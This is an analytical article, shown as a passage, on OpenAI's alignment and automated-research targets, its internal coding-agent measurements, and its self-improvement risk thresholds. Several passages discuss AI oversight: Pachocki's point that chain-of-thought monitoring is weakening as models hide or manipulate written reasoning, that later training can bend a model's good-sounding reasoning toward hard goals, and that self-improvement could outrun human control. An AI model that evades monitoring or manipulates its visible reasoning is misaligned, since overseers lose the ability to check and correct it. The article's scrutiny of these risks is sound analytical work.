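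OpenAI continued its alignment research. In *Hello World*, the opening post of a blog for early results, the company said that it studies how to develop AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". That is close to the Superalignment team's subject, but without the four-year deadline. Tech Brew reported that when the New Yorker asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The blog suggests that the company had dropped the label more than the research, though OpenAI does not state there how much computing power the research receives.

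### July 2027 and March 2028

OpenAI's July 2027 deadline for solving alignment now falls about eight months before its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Under the 2023 plan, the team would have needed to build an automated alignment researcher, check it and put it to work well before the deadline. A narrower system that only does alignment research could arrive sooner than a general AI researcher. But if OpenAI needs until March 2028 to build a system that can complete large research projects, it is hard to see how such a system could have finished the alignment project by July 2027.

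The time between the deadline for solving alignment and the possible arrival of superintelligence has also shrunk. If Altman was right in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, they could appear about seven months after that deadline and a month before the automated researcher is due.

The purpose of the automated researcher has changed too. In 2023, OpenAI planned for it to work on alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI described a system that would advance both "deep learning and alignment", and argued that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Such a system would therefore speed up the development of the AI that needs aligning as well as the alignment research.

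By a rough calculation from OpenAI's 2023 dates, solving alignment would take 48 months and building superintelligence could take about 78. If automation made both kinds of research ten times faster from the start, alignment would still come first, but the gap would fall from 30 months to three. If alignment research became only five times faster while superintelligence research became ten times faster, alignment would take almost ten months and superintelligence less than eight, so superintelligence would come first.

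There is some reason to expect the second case. Pachocki wrote in September that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Researchers can use a score to tell whether a new training method worked, but they often have to rely on judgement to assess progress in alignment. OpenAI could compensate by assigning a larger share of its automated researchers to alignment, but this would require a commitment like the one it made to the Superalignment team, which struggled to get what it had been promised.

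OpenAI no longer assumes that it will solve alignment in time. In *Research acceleration*, it said that it had yet to learn "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", that it could not count on safety work keeping pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) noted that many safety experts fear RSI will set off an "intelligence explosion" that outruns human control.

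The admission was about recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the 2023 goal was about superintelligence, but the two are closely linked because OpenAI expects to reach much more capable systems through automated research. A company that had solved superintelligence alignment would know how to keep that process safe, and OpenAI did not know how ten months before its deadline.

Pachocki's essay, published on the same day, gives a more detailed picture, and several of the gaps he described are in areas that the Superalignment team set out to study:

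- Rewarding a model for aligned behaviour works well on average, but can fail in situations that its training did not cover. Teaching good values through carefully chosen text has a different weakness. With enough later training on very hard goals, a model can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.
- Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and Pachocki thought it unlikely that they would develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.
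- To check its models, OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write.

OpenAI's chief scientist considered GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model at the time, significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had set itself the test of convincing the research community, but he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

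OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn or restated the four-year goal. Its September 2026 posts repeat the March 2028 target and give no date for solving alignment. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a condition rather than a deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their systems passed each new level of capability. The first level would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

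A condition of this kind protects people better than a deadline for solving alignment because it makes other teams wait before building stronger systems, whereas nothing stops those teams if researchers miss a deadline. But the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

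## The research intern and researcher targets set in October 2025

On 28 October 2025, seventeen months after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI again set target dates for an AI system that does research, this time not limited to alignment. Altman and Pachocki announced in a livestream that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also appears in the recording, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025).

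In a written recap, Altman called the dates "internal goals". They don't commit OpenAI to releasing anything, and the company could meet both targets by using the systems only internally. Some early coverage missed this, including TechRadar's, which took Altman to mean that the public would get a research intern in 2026 and pictured it as ChatGPT with added functions.

Altman wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. At that scale, even intern-level work could add up to a great deal of research. If each copy needed eight chips, 200,000 chips would run 25,000 copies at once. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI also planned to work on better algorithms and let its models think longer about each problem, an approach known as test-time compute.

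OpenAI's wider plan for computing power came to $1.4 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, put the period at eight years and wrote that OpenAI later reduced the plan to roughly $600 billion through 2030. The site called this a 57% cut, which compares totals over different periods. Spread evenly, the spending falls from $175 billion a year over eight years to $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030, a cut of about 31%. If those figures are right, OpenAI kept its March 2028 date despite planning to spend much less.

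Altman wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal," but said its possible impact was so large that publishing it was in the public interest. A reporter for The Information was struck by how specific the dates were for something that had long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on the day of the livestream. TechCrunch noted that this opened new ways to raise capital.

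### A research target in place of a date for AGI

Altman preferred these targets to a date for AGI because he thought people would never agree on what AGI meant. TechRadar quoted him as wanting to build an automated researcher and define that term "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". He described AGI as a transition already under way, in which AI overtakes people in one respect after another.

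A research target has advantages over a date for AGI. People can inspect the experiments, code and trained models that research produces. A date for automated research is also a better guide to how fast the technology will move, because research is the ability most closely tied to recursive self-improvement (RSI). A system could be useless at most human jobs and still speed up the development of AI. However, nobody had yet defined "automated AI researcher", the term Altman used in place of the overloaded "AGI".

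Pachocki came closest to defining the automated researcher on the livestream, where he described it as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" and said that an "automated AI researcher" was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Reporters described something stronger. The Decoder wrote of a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, expected original scientific research "from start to finish". A system could deliver a large project autonomously after a person had chosen the question, but research from start to finish would seem to include choosing it.

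Pachocki also said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. He gave only an outer limit, so superintelligence could come up to seven and a half years after the automated researcher, or much sooner. By September 2026, he strongly expected that AI could keep progressing at its recent speed until it was improving itself. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023 if development continued on its current path.

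### How OpenAI's wording changed

Nine days after the livestream, OpenAI wrote that existing systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". OpenAI was choosing the nearer of two round numbers rather than reporting a measurement, and it did not specify a scale.

How close AI was to being a researcher depends heavily on the scale. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that AI had progressed in a few years from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. If an AI researcher must be able to do a month's work, or about 160 hours, an hour is less than 1% of the way. If each doubling of task length counts as an equal step, AI was about 56% of the way, since going from five seconds to an hour takes about 9.5 doublings and going from an hour to 160 hours takes another 7.3. OpenAI based its own estimate on AI's success in intellectual competitions,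 where the problems are already set and have answers, whereas researchers often have to find the problem themselves without knowing whether they can solve it.

In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki described the researcher as a system that would speed up research and take over more and more of it, but that people could still steer and hold to account. They no longer used the word "autonomously", and they predicted only that in March 2028 AI systems might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

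The research intern had no official definition for most of the year before it was due. AI Productivity expected it to review literature, analyse data, run simulations and propose follow-up experiments. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published this definition on 6 September 2026, in the same post that declared the target met. The definition did not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in Altman's original target. OpenAI also wrote that the automated AI researcher would "work under human supervision" and that it was making "strong progress" towards building one by March 2028.

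| Date | What the AI would do | Role of people | Claim about March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025, Pachocki | Deliver "larger research projects" | None mentioned; the system works "autonomously" | Target, which OpenAI "may totally fail" to meet (Altman) |
| 6 November 2025, OpenAI | "Discover new knowledge" | AI may work alone or make people more effective | None; AI seems nearer 80% than 20% of the way |
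| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | A "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | Staff work "in tandem" with AI and people set direction | Forecast ("may") |
| 6 September 2026, OpenAI | Advance deep learning and alignment | People supervise | Target, with "strong progress" |

### A lower bar, a safety condition or loose phrasing

The difference between these versions could have a large effect on the pace of AI development. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the research and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. By a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the whole process then speeds up by a factor of

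S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its part almost instantly, f/s is close to zero and the speed-up is close to 1/(1 − f). Research could then be at most about 1.4 times as fast with 30% of the work automated, twice as fast with half, and 20 times as fast with 95%. A "significant fraction" could describe any of these. The formula is a simplification, because AI could also let OpenAI attempt more projects, and experiments still need chips and time. But OpenAI expects the same basic effect, as the tasks hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

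The June wording gives some reason to think OpenAI lowered the bar. A system that does a share of the research alongside people, which at least one rival may already have built, is a smaller achievement than one that completes large projects by itself. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If a quarter counts as a significant fraction, OpenAI's forecast for March 2028 describes a level Anthropic reached nineteen months earlier.

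However, Altman and Pachocki did not offer that forecast as a new definition, and they kept the automated researcher itself as a goal. In September OpenAI again gave the date for the researcher itself, and did not repeat the phrase about a fraction.

The added supervision may instead be a safety condition, which would limit how OpenAI uses the system but not what the system can do. Altman and Pachocki wrote in their June plan that "entirely automating everything" would be dangerous, and that people should keep setting direction and making trade-offs. In September, Pachocki argued that the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved in the process, not "getting there". This concern predates the security incident of July 2026. The June plan came before it, and in November 2025 OpenAI was already raising the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached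 RSI.

OpenAI has not specified what it means by supervision, which leaves the safety condition vague. A person could approve every experiment, which would slow research and give people time to notice problems. Or somebody could read a summary once a month while thousands of agents carry on working, which would do little of either. Pachocki himself reported that the company's main method of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable, so supervision in 2028 might be weaker than it sounds.

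OpenAI may also have been careless with its wording. The phrases come from a livestream, a plan for the general public and a post about measurements, and people speak more loosely in some of these than in others. Altman had made clear that OpenAI still had to work out what an automated researcher was. But Pachocki helped present both the 2025 target and the June plan, and as chief scientist he would know the difference between autonomous research and research in tandem with staff. The June plan also explains at some length why people should stay involved, so the change is hard to dismiss as a slip.

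The safety reading fits the September wording best, because in an essay published the same day, Pachocki gave safety as the reason for keeping people involved. The June forecast does seem more modest about what AI will be doing by March 2028. But neither text shows that OpenAI has given up on a system that can complete large projects alone.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by recording why its staff intervene in an agent's work. The records would show whether staff mostly correct mistakes, which means the system still needs help, or mostly approve sound steps as a precaution. The company could also have the system work without help, in a closed environment, on old research questions whose answers are known to the company but not available to the system.

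### What a checkable definition would need

To tell whether OpenAI has built an automated researcher, outsiders would need at least five things: the length of the tasks, the amount of human steering, who chooses the problems, the success rate and an independent judge. OpenAI has partly specified the first three for the intern and has specified less for the researcher.

| Element | Research intern | Automated AI researcher |
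|---|---|---|
| Task length | Up to "a few days" for some tasks | "Larger" projects, with no length given |
| Human steering | "Under human direction", with no amount given | "Autonomously" in 2025, "under human supervision" in 2026 |
| Who chooses the problems | People, by implication, since the tasks are "well-defined" | Unclear; people set direction in the June 2026 plan |
| Success rate | No threshold | No threshold |
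| Outside judge | None | None |

**Task length** is the easiest to specify. If a large project takes three months, or about 60 working days, it is 20 times as long as a three-day task. The length of task that AI can complete would have to double about every four months to grow that much in the eighteen months between the two targets. OpenAI's own descriptions imply faster recent growth, from "more than an hour" in November 2025 to "a few days" ten months later. Taking those phrases as one hour and 24 working hours gives a doubling time of just over two months. The comparison is rough, since "more than an hour" is only a minimum and OpenAI may have used different standards of success for the two statements. Still, task length alone gives no reason to think March 2028 is out of reach.

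An account of human steering needs to include how often people intervened and what kind of help they gave. The phrase "under human direction" covers both a person who corrects an agent once in three months and one who corrects it every afternoon, though the second contributes much more. The kind of help matters because a single hint about which method to try can be worth more than weeks of the work that follows.

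**The choice of problems** may be the most important gap. In September OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six activities: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. A system could be excellent at writing code and running experiments while people still decided what to work on. OpenAI wrote that its staff "still set our research priorities", but it has not specified whether they should still do so once the automated researcher is finished. The scheme could also give "significant fraction" a clear meaning if OpenAI stated how much of each activity AI had to do, and whether it was measuring this by working hours, computing power or finished results.

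A system's usefulness depends on its **success rate**. An agent that completes one three-month project in ten might be valuable if its results are quick to check, but nearly useless if each failure takes a person weeks to find. OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents succeed, but has never stated how often an agent must succeed to count as an intern or a researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that these estimates differ sharply between kinds of work, so a threshold would also have to specify a mix of tasks. Otherwise the company could raise the success rate by giving the agents easier jobs.

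No outside body judges whether OpenAI has met its research targets. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticised the company for setting the goal, defining it, measuring its own progress and assessing the result. This makes the targets weaker than the Superalignment target of 2023, which OpenAI could meet only by convincing other researchers. OpenAI believes the law should require AI companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, but a company can publish its own figures without letting anyone check them. Outside assessment is possible even when much of the evidence is secret. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a study of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, although The Rundown AI noted that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

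A complete definition could be short. OpenAI could promise, for example, that by March 2028 its system will finish at least half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled person three months. It could allow one human correction per project and ask outside researchers to choose the projects and judge the results. A different threshold or project length could also be reasonable. But if OpenAI writes the definition when it announces success, as it did with the intern, people outside the company will not know beforehand what to prepare for.

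### Whether the March 2028 date still stands

OpenAI does not appear to have changed the March 2028 date since repeating it in September 2026. Later that month, Altman told the audience at the company's developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). He was referring to the intern target, which OpenAI had already declared met. On 18 November, OpenAI published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's summary covers how much researchers use agents, how often the agents succeed and what staff think of the agents' judgement, but does not mention March 2028. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development".

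The date has not changed, but meeting it now depends on more than whether OpenAI can build the system. In October 2025 Altman warned that the company might fail. By September 2026, OpenAI was also warning that it might hold back, writing that rapid RSI was not necessarily something to pursue, that the decision must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", and that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. Limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November could delay the researcher further.

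If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, the research may have been harder than OpenAI expected, or the company may have been close to a working system and chosen to wait. People deciding how quickly to write new laws or retrain workers would need to know which, because in the second case the system could arrive as soon as OpenAI changed its mind.

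## OpenAI's internal measurements of the research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. The measurements concern how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents such as the company's Codex, which can write and run code, read files and work through multi-step tasks without a person typing each command.

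OpenAI took the figures from internal logs and GPU allocation records. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), which appeared on a Korean programmers' forum as a guide to OpenAI's post, pointed out that AI laboratories often say their research is speeding up but rarely publish what their researchers spend on agents or how often the agents succeed. OpenAI called the measurements preliminary. They cover most of the agent use in its research organisation, and "researcher" means anyone who works there, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

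Most of the figures show how much people use the agents, and Gear Live described the evidence as mostly about spending. Only the success rates directly measure whether an agent can do an intern's work. OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November, some based on a revised method.

| Measure | September post | November post |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day (October) |
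| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | Success rates generally rising (January to July) | 46% completed without help (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | Over half of successes needed human help (last six months) | 35% completed without help (October) |

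### Running time

The figure that attracted the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. OpenAI compared the total for all the research organisation's agents with the number of days its staff worked. Before June 2026, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff had worked.

The ratio measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Kahn opened his report for Fortune by writing that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each day that OpenAI's researchers work, but OpenAI had counted only hours. Popular AI (2026) explained in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that an agent that keeps retrying a failed job adds running time just as a productive one does. The ratio can also fall when agents improve. If a new model needs one hour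 for a task that took the old model two, it does the same work in half the agent-workdays.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz wondered whether the apparent gain was just "an AI working 24 hours a day while a human works eight" (Tunguz (2026), *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*). This is consistent with the arithmetic, since one agent running day and night completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours. But four agents running for a little over six hours each give the same total and require more work from the researcher, who has to set four tasks and check four results.

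The ratio is also an average, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. If nine researchers in a group of ten each ran one agent-workday a day and the tenth ran 22, the group would average 3.1. By October, heavy use was no longer confined to a few people, as The Rundown AI reported that more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. Even so, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* was right to treat the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

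### Spending

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computing needed to run the models, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day. Tunguz put the annual cost of the heaviest use at up to $2.5 million per researcher.

OpenAI valued this use at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, noted that these are not the company's actual costs. A rise in the dollar figure also need not mean that more work was done. When the median reached $2,400 in October, 62% above September, OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that staff might have switched to more expensive models, or that the behaviour of the models and the software around them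 might have changed.

The growth is still too large to dismiss. The median roughly quadrupled in the two months from mid-August, which matches an estimate by Epoch AI. Emberson reached that estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by fitting separate trends to the periods before and after the growth rate changed.

Rapid adoption shows that researchers find agents worth using, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI has built a research intern, because people with very different jobs adopted them too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper written largely by OpenAI staff, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT was more than 50 times as large in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median legal employee's was 13 times as large. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI,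 "like pretty much everyone else", saw agent use take off in 2026 (Willison (2026)).

### Experiments and kinds of work

OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments run per "active experimenter". In August 2026, this number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had restricted some of its training that summer. It rose as use of Codex grew, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without help from agents.

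Counting experiments measures research progress more closely than counting hours, though a decisive test and a botched one count the same. OpenAI's November post listed experiments and lines of code among the "outputs" of research. Both are intermediate steps, since a laboratory can run twice as many experiments and learn little more if the extra ones test poor ideas.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six activities in Epoch AI's scheme and measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output.

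Token counts overstate some kinds of work and understate others. A decision to abandon a project might take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did a lot of it. The counts also exclude people's work, so an outsider can't tell how much of the planning agents have taken over without knowing how much researchers still do. OpenAI described the researchers' part only in general terms, saying that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

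Some of the better evidence that agents replace human effort comes from requests for technical support. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer of these in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help, and as far as the company knew, they had not moved their questions to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, though Kahn wrote that several had stopped. The researchers presumably found help elsewhere, and troubleshooting is the kind of well-defined task an intern might do.

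### Success rates by task length

To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI had another AI agent judge the tasks that researchers had given to their agents. The judge also grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. OpenAI included only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning solid evidence of whether the work had succeeded. It left out uncertain cases and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

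From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are the estimated time for a person, not the agent's running time as Kahn described them. An agent might take much less time, or more.

The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. The Rundown AI reported that the completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed the longer tasks more often in October than the shorter ones in March.

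One reason to be careful with these rates is that they leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents attempt 100 tasks, and 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The omission could matter more for research than for ordinary programming, because it is often unclear whether an experiment was well designed or an analysis drew the right conclusion.

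Another is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes reported that from August to mid-October agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If they shifted to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without the agents improving at either. OpenAI acknowledged that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise. Such changes could also hide improvement, since the company had found in September that its researchers were giving agents more ambitious work over time.

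The classifier can also misjudge whether a task succeeded or how long a person would have taken. OpenAI described measures of this kind as "complex to develop and validate". If the classifier tends to accept plausible but faulty work, it could overstate success most on difficult tasks, where faults are hardest to see.

Agents completed 25% of complex inference coding tasks without help. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. Those should count as successes for an intern, who by OpenAI's definition works under human direction. The description on Udinmwen's TechRadar article, which says that agents "fail 75%" of the tasks, therefore overstates how often they fail.

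### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Even an agent that succeeds every time speeds up only the parts of research it takes on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project takes 100 days. Agents make 60 days' worth of the work five times faster, so that it takes 12 days, and the other 40 days stay as they are. The project now takes 52 days, and research is about 1.9 times as fast. By Amdahl's law:

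S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so research could be at most 2.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require agents to take on some of the other work.

| Share of work that agents speed up | How much faster that work becomes | How much faster the whole becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 times | 1.9 times |
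| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 60% | No limit | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.8 times |

Raising the agents' speed from five times to ten adds less to the overall speed-up than extending their help from 60% of the work to 80%. Supervision reduces the gain. If checking the agents' work took researchers 10 extra days in the example, the project would take 62 days and the speed-up would fall to 1.6.

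This is why the small share of planning in the agents' output matters. If people still decide which ideas to test and which results to believe, those decisions are part of the 40 days that do not shrink. Waiting for computing power is also part of those 40 days, which in the example now make up 77% of the schedule, up from 40%. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its individual measures, though many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

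In a survey of 101 staff reported in the November post, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, and research does not grow in strict proportion to headcount. But it is well below the threefold gain that some readers took from the running-time figure.

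Planning may be becoming less of a bottleneck. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the same post criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate important insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If agents begin to supply good ideas as well as code, they will speed up a larger share of the work, and the limit of 2.5 in the example will rise.

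### Whether the intern meets OpenAI's definition

There is good evidence for the first part of OpenAI's definition, that the system can do well-defined research tasks when people direct it. Agents write research code, diagnose faults and monitor experiments, and researchers rely on them so much that they have stopped asking colleagues for some kinds of help. The frequent interventions are consistent with this definition because it allows for human direction. In March, however, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the goal was an "autonomous" research intern, and the interventions would be a problem under that wording.

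The definition also covers some tasks that would take a person a few days, but there is much less evidence about those. The longest tasks with a figure in the text of the September post would take a person four to eight hours, and the success rates reported from the November post stop at the same length. OpenAI's chart also leaves out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which makes it less informative about tasks that researchers rarely delegate, and these may include tasks lasting several days.

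The October rates allow a rough estimate for longer tasks. If three hours is typical of the two-to-four-hour group and six hours is typical of the next, doubling the length of a task cut unaided success from 46% to 35%, or by about a quarter. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete about 20% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without help. Treating a three-day task as four independent six-hour parts, each with a 35% chance of success, gives only 1.5%. That is probably too pessimistic, since the same method would predict 21% for six-hour tasks from the three-hour rate, and agents achieved 35%.

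Agents would succeed at a higher rate than either estimate if a person corrected them along the way. OpenAI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 also make it plausible that its systems can do several days' worth of expert work, at least where success is easy to check. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so OpenAI could meet it with a system that completes only a minority of tasks of this length.

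OpenAI's claim is therefore probably true as worded, but the figures it discussed do not establish the most demanding part of it. They support a weaker claim, that the assistant handles many tasks of up to a day and often needs help with longer ones. That is still a large change from January, when the median researcher made only modest use of agents. eWeek's description of the intern as a "parallel execution layer around human researchers" fits the evidence better than the idea of a junior colleague who takes an assignment and returns with results days later.

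### What outsiders would need to confirm it

The most useful addition would be a success rate for tasks that take a person two to five days, along with the number of tasks, the share with uncertain outcomes and the amount of human help. OpenAI can already identify long tasks. Johnston and colleagues used an automated system to estimate the length of Codex requests, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only requests, so it does not show how often Codex succeeded.

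Experienced outside researchers could then check a random sample of the classifier's verdicts, including its estimates of how long each task would take a person. Because some of the material is commercially sensitive, a handful of reviewers could work under confidentiality agreements and publish only how often they agreed with the classifier. OpenAI could also give each new model the same set of tasks, so that a rise in the success rate would reflect better agents rather than researchers choosing easier work for them.

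To judge whether the intern speeds up research, Popular AI wanted to know how many of the extra experiments are valid, pass evaluation, change what researchers do next and lead to an improvement in a model. It also recommended tracking the time people spend on supervision. Even with those numbers, it would be hard to separate the effect of agents from that of extra computing power. OpenAI could do so by randomly choosing projects to go without agents for a few weeks, keeping their computing power the same, and comparing the results. OpenAI knows from its survey that researchers would be reluctant to take part.

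OpenAI said it published the measurements to inform public debate, but both the data and the presentation need work to serve that purpose. Willison observed that the post, which was meant to help the public follow the progress of recursive self-improvement (RSI), did not "even bother to expand the acronym."

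## Outside tests and forecasts of automated AI research

OpenAI's usage figures show how heavily its researchers rely on agents, but they are a poor guide to how close those agents are to doing research alone. Formal tests measure this more directly. If current trends continued, models would be able to complete project-length tasks in well-specified technical work around the time of OpenAI's March 2028 target. Models are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing, and tests of that ability show little improvement.

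### OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles AI abilities that could cause severe harm. AI self-improvement is one of its main categories, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a category until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must have safeguards even during development. The self-improvement thresholds date from April 2025, and METR (2026) was still applying that version of the framework when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

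| Standard | What the AI must do | Latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI declared it reached in September 2026 |
| High | Help as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | GPT-6 Astra fell short in September 2026 |
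| Automated AI researcher | Larger research projects, under human supervision | OpenAI's target is March 2028 |
| Critical | Surpass human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | GPT-5.6 Sol fell short in June 2026, according to METR |

The verdict on Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published three days before the company announced its research intern. The verdict is compatible with that announcement, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer. But the intern standard depends on which tasks a system can do, while High depends on how much the system affects OpenAI's research. Giving every researcher a good engineer would double the number of people at work. OpenAI's October staff survey implied that agents made each person about 1.7 times as productive, so by this rough comparison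 the company was already close to High.

An automated researcher that completes large projects would probably exceed High, because High describes an assistant, and an assistant still needs somebody to run the project. It might not reach Critical, which requires research to become five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if AI takes over at least 80% of the research, and OpenAI has not set a target share for its automated researcher. If the system did reach Critical, OpenAI would need safeguards before it finished building the system. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, objects that OpenAI has never defined what safeguards would be good enough at that level.

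OpenAI based its verdict on Astra on five groups of tests:

- **Debugging.** Astra tried to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days. It scored 78.05%, equal to 32 of the 41. That was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI associates with High.
- **Chip code.** Astra did well at writing fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
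- **Training a small model.** The task is to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of the original time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat Sol, but OpenAI noted that the test does not show an ability to run training at the largest scale.
- **Improving a trained model.** An agent has five hours and one chip to raise an existing small model's score on a benchmark.
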